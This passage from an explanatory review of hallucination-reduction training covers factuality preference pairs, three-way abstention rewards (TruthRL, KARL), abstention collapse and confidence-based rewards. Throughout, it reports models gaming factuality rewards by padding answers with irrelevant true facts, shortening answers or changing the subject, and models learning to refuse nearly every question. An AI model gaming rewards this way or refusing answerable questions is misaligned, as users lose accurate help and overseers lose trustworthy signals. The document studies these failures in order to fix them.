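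More elaborate checking can also make a model less factual. Lin and colleagues tried to exclude sentences that needed no fact-check, such as "Of course", from the factuality score. The classifier used to identify these sentences was unreliable, and the trained model's FActScore on biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%.

### Shorter answers instead of more accurate ones

Giving fewer facts can raise a model's FActScore, and Gu and colleagues' biography tests show how much this can matter. The last column gives a rough F₁@K calculated from the average counts, with K set to 17, about the number of correct facts before training.

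| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct facts | False facts | FActScore | F₁ with K = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% | 0.51 |
| Tian's method | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% | 0.56 |
| Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% | 0.55 |

Mask-DPO halved the number of false facts but also removed 28% of the correct ones. It has the best FActScore of the three methods, though it is no better than Tian's simpler method when coverage is also considered.

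Shorter answers can be desirable when the subject is obscure. A model trained with Lin's factuality pairs gave a brief answer about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, whereas a model trained with ordinary DPO gave a detailed one full of errors. The first model still wrote at length about the well-known actor Ji Sung. A developer can check for this pattern by reporting answer length separately for familiar and obscure subjects.

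The developer can also remove the length bias from the pairs. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that when VeriScore picks the chosen answer in each pair, it tends to be the shorter one, and that training on these pairs with DPO makes the model's answers much shorter. The researchers therefore matched the answers in each pair for length, which left 3,700 pairs. Matching prevents the model from learning that short answers are preferred, but it discards any pair in which the shorter answer was better because it left out a fabricated claim.

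### Pairs that go out of date

Each of these datasets records the mistakes one model made at one time. A model trained on the pairs might stop inventing birth dates but begin to invent prizes instead. If none of the rejected answers mentions a prize, nothing in the data discourages the new error. Continuing to train on the same pairs only pushes the model further from mistakes it has already stopped making.

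Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs written by another model, InternLM2 7B. Accuracy, as measured by ANAH-v2, reached 59%, compared with 78% for pairs from Llama itself. Pairs from another model can still help, as when Tian used answers from Llama 1 to improve Llama 2, but a developer who reuses an old dataset on a new model loses part of the benefit.

The remedy is to sample new answers from the updated model, check them and build new pairs, perhaps several times. Online RL does this throughout training, and in a direct comparison in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* it reduced errors more than DPO on fixed pairs. But the fact-checker must then check every answer the model produces during training.

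## Reward rules that let the model say "I don't know"

Checking answers throughout training is easiest when each question has one short correct answer. The developer then decides how many points the model gets for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. If only correct answers earn points, the model learns to guess. If wrong answers lose points, abstaining can score better than guessing. Penalizing wrong answers has more than halved the hallucination rate in some experiments, but in others it has produced a model that answers nothing.

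### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that does not deduct marks for wrong answers. A model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. A wrong guess and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only raise the model's score. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley and proposed scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

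Pretraining produces some errors before any reward applies. Kalai and colleagues prove that writing only true statements is in a sense harder than telling true statements from false ones, so a base model will make mistakes wherever it cannot learn to tell them apart. For example, nothing else about a person predicts their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated to its training data, which pretraining encourages.

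Post-training could replace these errors with abstentions, but developers also compare their models on benchmarks, which often reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades chat answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that new hallucination benchmarks will do little good while the main ones still reward guessing. Right-or-wrong scoring discourages abstention more directly when developers use it as a training reward. Two of the experiments below did so, and the models almost completely stopped abstaining.

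### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda,$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The threshold is one half when λ is 1 and three quarters when λ is 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when λ is 1, which earns it 0.2 points on average, and abstain when λ is 3, because answering would lose it 0.6 points on average. Right-or-wrong scoring sets λ to 0, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. If abstaining earns *r* points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (λ + *r*)/(1 + λ), so a bonus for abstaining raises the threshold, as a harsher penalty for errors does.

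Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each benchmark question, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for mistakes. The penalty is 3 for a threshold of 0.75 (the paper misprints it as 2) and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. When the penalty is stated, a single model can adapt its answers and do well at every setting, whereas a hidden penalty favors models that often abstain at some settings and models that rarely do at others.

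The three-way reward also fixes a weakness in the Sydney example, where the rule gave 1 point to every answer without a falsehood, so abstaining scored as well as correcting the user. With rewards of −1 for agreeing, 1 for correcting and 0 for abstaining, and β at 1, the ideal policy corrects the user 68% of the time, abstains 17% and agrees 15%. With a smaller β, it would almost always correct the user, because the grader knows the right answer. The threshold matters on new questions, where the model has only its own estimate of how likely it is to be right.

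### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this reward in GRPO with λ set to 1. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention on the same question, a binary reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else scores both at −1, so the pair provides no training signal. The three-way reward scores them −1 and 0, so training makes abstention more likely. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer scores highest and training favours it most.

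The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages supplied for each. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, both with and without retrieved documents. Their baselines included SFT on the reference answers, ordinary RLHF, and RLKF, which trains on preferences derived from what the model knows. Another baseline was R-Tuning, a form of SFT that teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to any question it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

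The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieval. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly.

| Training | Correct | Hallucination rate | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| SFT | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 51% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% | 57% |
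| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 62% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| GRPO, three-way reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

TruthRL cut the hallucination rate from 43.5% to 19.4% and also increased the number of correct answers. Most of that increase probably came from practice at using the documents, since training with the binary reward raised accuracy even more. The fairest estimate of the lost helpfulness comes from comparing the two GRPO runs. Per hundred questions, the model trained with the three-way reward gave 3.7 fewer correct answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with the binary reward.

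Without retrieved documents, the drop in accuracy was more noticeable. On CRAG, Llama's hallucination rate fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. Qwen's hallucination rate fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its accuracy fell from 30.6% to 24.9%, a loss of nearly a fifth of its correct answers, and it abstained on two thirds of the questions.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, again with Llama and retrieval.

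| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Hallucination rate | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best, but their main measure, accuracy minus the hallucination rate, scores answers by the same rule used to train the zero-reward model. If users valued an abstention at half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 points to 49.2. The right setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in the intended use.

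Online training did better than fixed preference pairs. The hallucination rate on CRAG was 43.7% after DPO on fixed pairs that preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer for questions beyond the model's knowledge. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the rate to 29.5% by the third round, but a fourth round raised it to 33.9%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.0% to 84.6% after TruthRL training, whereas the model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91% of the problems. Wei and colleagues did not test whether people found the trained models more useful in conversation.

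### How the same reward can teach a model to refuse everything

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL's reward on NaturalQuestions. At the smallest of three batch sizes, the model soon abstained on every question. It then stopped learning, because every answer in a group earned the same reward. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". They point out that early in training, most groups with abstentions also contain wrong answers but no correct ones, so abstaining nearly always looks like the better choice.

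Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically why the KL penalty fails to prevent this. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a question rather than abstaining, and let *v* be the log-odds of answering, so that *a* = σ(*v*). Write *m* for the average reward of answering, (1 + λ)*p* − λ, and *v*₀ for the log-odds in the reference model. Training moves *v* in proportion to

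$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the reference model. Both are multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The gradients from the reward and the KL penalty therefore both approach zero as the model stops answering.

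A model that rarely answers has few chances to earn a reward for answering well. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so answers that have become rare contribute little to it.

A policy that always abstains also incurs only a small KL penalty. Suppose the reference model abstains on 12% of questions, its answers are right 40% of the time, λ is 1 and β is 0.01. The reference model averages −0.18 points per question. A policy that always abstains scores 0 minus a KL penalty of 0.01 × ln(1/0.12), or about −0.02, which is better than the reference model. KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, would grow without limit as the policy's probability of answering approached zero, but RLHF does not use it.

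If the model could set its answer rate separately for each question, the outcome would be much better. On questions where answering pays, *m* is positive and the answer rate would rise. The collapse needs three conditions at once:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decisions on different questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range, so the hard questions drag down the answer rate on the easy ones.
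- The model itself chooses whether to abstain during training.

In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. A developer watching the average reward would get no warning of the collapse. The reward would seem to show progress, because it rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering.

The results in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fit the first condition well. The team used GRPO to train two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and various rewards for abstaining.

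| Reward for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B: correct, wrong, abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Before training, Granite would have averaged −0.06 points per question by answering everything, and Qwen3 would have averaged 0.35. Abstaining on everything would have scored higher only for Granite, when the reward for abstaining was 0 or 0.3. Those were the two runs in which the model stopped answering most questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, but these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

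A collapse also occurred in one TruthRL experiment. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, Llama abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The likely reason is that a crude check rejects many correct answers because of their wording, so answering earns less reward on average than abstaining. Developers should measure how often the grader rejects correct answers before penalising errors.

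### How GRPO can move the threshold

Even without a collapse, GRPO may not apply the penalty that the developer chose. Suppose λ is 3, GRPO draws eight answers to a question and seven of them abstain. If the eighth is correct, its reward is 1, and its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, after GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If the eighth is wrong, its reward is −3, but its advantage is only about −2.6, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty and keeps its sign.

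When answers are rare, the model therefore learns to answer any question it is more likely to get right than wrong, whatever the value of λ. Setting λ to 3 is meant to make the model abstain on a question it gets right 60% of the time, but GRPO raises the answer rate on such a question while answers are rare. Once groups contain several answers, the size of the penalty matters again and lowers the rate. Che and colleagues calculate that the rate settles at roughly one over the group size, which developers usually choose for computational reasons.

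TruthRL avoids this problem because its intended threshold is already one half when λ is 1. A developer who wants a stricter threshold could use a version of GRPO that subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation, though this change alone would not prevent a collapse.

### Tests on two language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short trivia questions. They restricted the first token of each reply to two options, one to begin an answer and one to refuse, so they could directly read the probability that the model would answer. The training mixture combined questions the model usually got right with enough hard ones that answering every question lost points.

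They then measured the answer rate on 500 other questions that the 1.5B model could answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else, including the KL penalty. The median stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. By the end, the reward gradient in the collapsed model was zero and the KL gradient was nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

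The 7B model was more cautious at the start, answering about half of the questions it could answer. It also stopped answering within ten steps and gave no answers for about 6,000 more, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that it can take extremely long, and few developers would wait for it. The researchers ran the 7B model only once.

The experiments used a method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's use of that division did not cause the collapse. However, Che and colleagues built the mixture to meet their first condition, and a forced choice at the first token is simpler than how an assistant usually declines. They have not tested refusals in free-form text, and their proofs do not cover an ordinary transformer with all its parameters shared.

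TruthRL's success is compatible with this. With retrieval, Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG before training, so the first condition probably did not hold. Without retrieval, it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, but after training it still answered more than half the questions. Real networks can presumably separate easy questions from hard ones better than the simplified models in the proofs, at least sometimes. Before training, a developer can check the first condition by scoring the model's forced answers on the training questions. During training, it is worth tracking the answer rate on questions the model is known to get right.

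### Training the model to state its confidence

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *Y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule, so the model earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of being right. If the model is right 30% of the time, reporting 0.3 loses it 0.21 points on average, and reporting 0.9 loses it 0.57. After training, the developer chooses λ and shows "I don't know" whenever the reported confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). The same model can be used in a quiz app with a threshold of 0.5 and in a medical service with a threshold of 0.9.

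Because the model always reports a confidence, the factor that vanished when the model stopped answering no longer appears. But the score must still change with the reported confidence across the whole range. When Che and colleagues gave every report below the threshold the same score, the reported confidence stopped improving there and the results got worse.

The bonus α for being correct is also necessary. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues show that any α above 1 rewards greater accuracy.

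The researchers then trained the same models on the same mixture with α set to 2. In the 1.5B model, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In the 7B model, 98% of questions were above the threshold, accuracy reached 94%, and the loss was 0.05. The researchers measured confidence by applying a linear probe to the network's activations. They did not test confidence stated in words, which is what an ordinary user would see. They cite evidence that such statements reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is correct.

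*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) had already introduced RLCR, which trains models to state a numerical confidence. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier loss, which is equivalent to setting α to 1. According to Che's analysis, this is not quite enough, because a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no initial incentive to improve. This may matter little in practice, since few models start that way. The main rewards in two related methods, SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt, score only the confidence, so a model could in principle raise its reward by answering hard questions worse.

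Wei and colleagues describe RLCR as effective for calibration, but object that a model that always answers will still state falsehoods about things it does not know. This is true of RLCR used alone, but a confidence threshold at deployment would turn low-confidence answers into abstentions. Its success would depend on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on new kinds of questions.

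### Adjusting the reward to what the model knows

Gao and colleagues kept abstention in training and changed when it earns a reward. In their method, KARL, the reward depends on the group of answers GRPO samples for each question. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this rule and half use a plain reward for correct answers, so the model practises recalling what it knows before it learns to abstain. In the second stage, every question uses the new rule.

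The table shows results on NaturalQuestions without retrieval. The last two columns give each model's score per hundred questions, with a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each error.

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Correct answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
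| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 | −110.5 |
| Correct answers only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 | −152.0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 | −46.3 |

KARL avoids the most severe over-refusal. It gives more correct answers than either the original model or TruthRL's reward, and Gao and colleagues rank it first on a reliability measure that penalises both errors and excessive abstention. But it also makes more errors than TruthRL's reward, which scores higher for both models under a strict penalty. KARL treats a question as answerable if any sampled answer is right, and then penalises abstention as heavily as a false answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt has an 83% chance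 of at least one correct answer in eight, so KARL can favour answering even when the model's chance of being right is well below one half.

KARL's results depend on how its training is staged. When Gao and colleagues used only the plain reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. When they skipped the plain reward, accuracy fell to 36.0%. KARL also reduced performance on other skills less than TruthRL did. On the reasoning problems in BBH, TruthRL's reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, because the model abstained on 28% of the problems. Llama's accuracy with KARL was 62.5%.

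*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more abrupt collapse into refusal in agents that search Wikipedia over several steps. Correct answers earned 1, wrong answers 0 and refusals only 0.05, so refusing should earn more on average only when the chance of being right is below 5%. Yet an agent not already trained to search refused 99.9% of questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusing is much easier to learn than searching. An agent first trained on 5,000 example searches answered more than half the questions even when refusing earned 0.8.

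The method then sets the reward for each question based on the model's earlier success rate on it, and lowers the reward whenever the agent refuses more often than expected. At the preferred setting, refusing earns more reward on average than answering when that success rate is below about 25%. For the agent with prior training, this raised accuracy on attempted questions from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The method needs an extra round of sampling before training to estimate the success rates.

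*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a lighter adjustment, with smaller gains. It kept TruthRL's rewards and changed only the credit that GRPO gives to abstentions, raising it on questions where most attempts had failed and lowering it where most had succeeded. In a single training run, this improved the balance between missed and needless abstentions on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost no change in accuracy.

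### Error and abstention rates of released models

Released assistants differ widely in how often they abstain. OpenAI measures this on SimpleQA with a ChatGPT-based grader. Its *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to Kalai's paper, compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
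|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is more accurate by two percentage points, but if a correct answer earns one point, any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini, so it abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. This comparison, like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on sycophancy, does not isolate the effect of the reward, because OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as o4-mini's successor in a new generation of models. The change also did not extend to the whole family, as gpt-5-main abstained on only about 7% of SimpleQA questions.

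AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, already deducts a point for each wrong answer. Che and colleagues report that at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models in its 2025 results scored below zero, which means they gave more wrong answers than right ones and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The results show that overconfidence was common in 2025, but they don't show which reward each developer had used. A model can also raise its score by knowing more as well as by abstaining more.

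Wei and colleagues compare released models, as well as one model before and after TruthRL. The figures are averages over their four question sets.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 66.7% | 32.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 28.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | 28.6% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B after TruthRL | 50.9% | 21.0% | 28.1% |

The change from o3 to GPT-5 resembles the one on SimpleQA but is much smaller, and it is hard to interpret for the same reason. The two Llama rows differ only in whether the model received TruthRL training. With that training, the hallucination rate fell by about a quarter with no loss of correct answers. The 8B model improved more, but it had made more errors to begin with.

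## Rewards from fact-checking long answers

Unlike the answer to a short question, a biography may contain thirty claims to check, and a developer who wants to reward accuracy has to combine the verdicts into one number. If that number is simply the share of claims that a web search supports, a model can raise it by padding its answer with facts nobody asked for. Researchers have therefore added a reward for relevance, given zero reward to any answer that contains an error, or replaced the search with signals from the model's own activations. Each approach reduced hallucination, but they differ widely in the resources they require and the errors they miss.

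### Why the share of supported claims is not enough

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, compared reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, with counterparts that do not. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, the share of claims that were hallucinated was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ 32B than for Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code causes this because it ignores factuality. Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, found that such training increases hallucination, and they propose checking the facts in each step of the reasoning.

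The Meta researchers checked the final answer, using VeriScore as the reward. They describe two ways a model can raise its share of supported claims without becoming more useful. It can say less, because one correct claim scores as well as fifty, or it can change the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that details were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

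To prevent both, they combined three terms. If VeriScore finds *T* claims in an answer and the search results support *F* of them, the reward is

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + w_d \log(1+F) + w_r W,$$

where *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights *w_d* and *w_r* set the value of detail and relevance. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, and it also favours detail a little, since one correct claim out of one earns 0.5 and nine out of nine earn 0.9. But an answer with no claims, such as "I don't know", earns zero from the first two terms, no more than an answer in which every claim is false. Unlike the three-way rewards for short questions, this reward gives the model little reason to decline a question, though it can still gain by dropping a doubtful claim.

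The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000 synthetic questions, first with SFT on the model's own most accurate answers and then with GRPO. The table gives averages over the six test sets. The win rates are against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Hallucination rate | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 44.1% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
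| SFT, then DPO | 32.2% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision only | 30.3% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*w_d* = 0.01) | 25.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*w_r* = 0.1) | 31.9% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (*w_d* = 0.01, *w_r* = 0.1) | 32.9% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*w_d* = 0.1, *w_r* = 0.1) | 33.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The abstract describes a reward for precision, detail and relevance, but the headline model was trained without the detail part. Its hallucination rate is 23.1 percentage points below the original model's, and its answers contain 23% more supported claims and were judged no less helpful.

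Brevity was a problem mainly in SFT, where training the model to imitate the most accurate of ten answers reduced its supported claims by a quarter. Online training on precision alone increased the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding the detail term without the relevance term gave the lowest hallucination rate but also the lowest win rate, because the model added general statements that were true but irrelevant. With *w_d* at 0.01, going from 20 supported claims to 40 raises the reward by less than 0.01, so some of that run's extra detail may be due to chance.

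DPO reached nearly the same hallucination rate as the headline model but lost much more helpfulness. This comparison favors online training because the preference pairs for DPO did not account for relevance. GRPO with a reward for precision alone is a fairer comparison, and its hallucination rate was 1.9 points lower than DPO's and its win rate 5.7 points higher.

The relevance result does not depend on a single judge, because the small Llama model judged relevance during training and GPT-4o judged it in the test. The evidence on accuracy is narrower, because VeriScore supplied both the reward and the test scores, although with different underlying models, and no people checked the claims. The researchers estimate that human checking would cost about $4 per answer. Part of the gain may also come from the model stating facts that are easy to find online. The study does not report results in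 mathematics, code or other general skills.

### Giving zero to any answer with an error

A relevance reward needs a second judge, which the model may also learn to exploit. Chen and colleagues instead changed the factual reward so that padding an answer would not increase it. In Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), a verifier checks the whole answer against passages retrieved from the web. The reward is 1 if the passages contradict nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise. Omissions and claims that the passages don't mention do not count as errors.

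The two biographies of Ada Lovelace from the discussion of preference pairs show the difference. Biography A had one false claim out of four, and B had three out of nine. The table assumes that the documents show whether each claim is true, except for the invented detail in the fifth row.

| Answer | True claims | Precision term, *F*/(*T* + 1) | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.60 | 0 |
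| B | 6 of 9 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B with ten true facts about London added | 16 of 19 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B without its false claims | 6 of 6 | 0.86 | 1 |
| The same, plus an invented detail that no document mentions | 6 of 7 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | no claims | 0 | 1 |

Under Binary RAR, adding true facts about London to a biography does not make up for a false date of death. But an abstention earns the same reward as a flawless biography, and so does a biography with a made-up claim that nobody can check.

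Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on real user requests and compared several kinds of training. The SFT and DPO data came from the model's own answers, ranked by VeriScore. The other rewards included a general judge's rating of quality from 0 to 10 and the share of claims that VeriScore found to be supported. The hallucination rates below are per claim for long answers and per question for short ones.

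| Training | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill and quality tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on the general judge's scores made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised its score by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to elaboration. Training on VeriScore removed many errors, but the model's AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. The model had learned to add correct but barely relevant facts and to replace specific details with broad, trivially true statements. Training on binary RAR removed slightly more errors from long answers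 and lowered the AlpacaEval score by less than one point.

The VeriScore baseline had no relevance term, and adding one raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% in Meta's experiment. Binary RAR is therefore better than rewarding only the share of supported claims, but nobody has shown that it is better than Meta's full recipe. Its advantage on long answers comes mostly from biographies, where its hallucination rate was 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for VeriScore. On WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, the rates were almost equal, at 29.2% for Binary RAR and 29.5% for VeriScore. The gap was wider on Qwen3 4B, where Binary RAR lowered the average rate for long answers from 66.2% to 37.7% and VeriScore lowered it only to 46.9%.

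The accuracy results are somewhat trustworthy because the test differed from the reward. In the test, GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and a smaller version checked whether documents supported each one, whereas the reward used Qwen3 32B to look for contradictions. The scores on general skills are slightly less reliable because Chen and colleagues used the same benchmarks to decide when to stop training, which favours checkpoints that happened to do well on them.

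On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer false claims per biography. By contrast, Mask-DPO removed more than a quarter of the correct facts from Llama's biographies, although the two experiments used different models and fact-checkers.

The training has more of a drawback on short questions, where the model gives fewer correct answers. When allowed to say "I don't know", the trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. It correctly answered 40.2% of the PopQA questions it attempted, up from 22.3% before training, and 60.9% of those it attempted on GPQA, up from 49.4%. That works out to about 18 correct answers per hundred PopQA questions, down from 20, and about 44 on GPQA, down from 49. It also gave 44 fewer wrong answers per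 hundred questions on PopQA and 22 fewer on GPQA. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so training had not erased the facts.

The version that Chen and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives the same headline results for Qwen3 8B. Hallucination falls by 39.3% on long answers and 54.4% on short ones, both relative to the starting rate. The abstract of the first version gave percentage-point drops on PopQA and GPQA as "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers". The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

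### What the theorem promises

The ICML version also adds a theorem. Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of answers without errors. This follows from the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*r*/β). All error-free answers have a reward of 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and their proportions stay the same. If the reference model makes an error with probability *e*, the ideal policy does so with probability

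$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

where the *e* raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, answers wrongly 15% of the time, and abstains 5% of the time. As β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear and the other two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%. The model is then correct 94% of the time (80/85) and abstains 6% of the time (5/85). In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls this limit the "filtered model" and proves that, of all policies that never make an error, it is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence.

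The guarantee is limited because it assumes that training can adjust every answer to every prompt separately. On a new question, the model can't identify which of its possible answers the verifier would reject. At the opposite extreme, the model treats many questions alike, and training can change only how often it answers them. When it answers, it is right 80/95 of the time (84%) and earns 0.84 on average. Abstaining always earns 1, so only the KL penalty keeps the model answering.

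| β | Separate adjustment: correct, wrong, abstained | One shared answer rate: correct, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88%, 6%, 6% | 79%, 15%, 6% |
| 0.25 | 94%, 0%, 6% | 77%, 14%, 9% |
| 0.05 | 94%, 0%, 6% | 38%, 7%, 55% |
| 0.01 | 94%, 0%, 6% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

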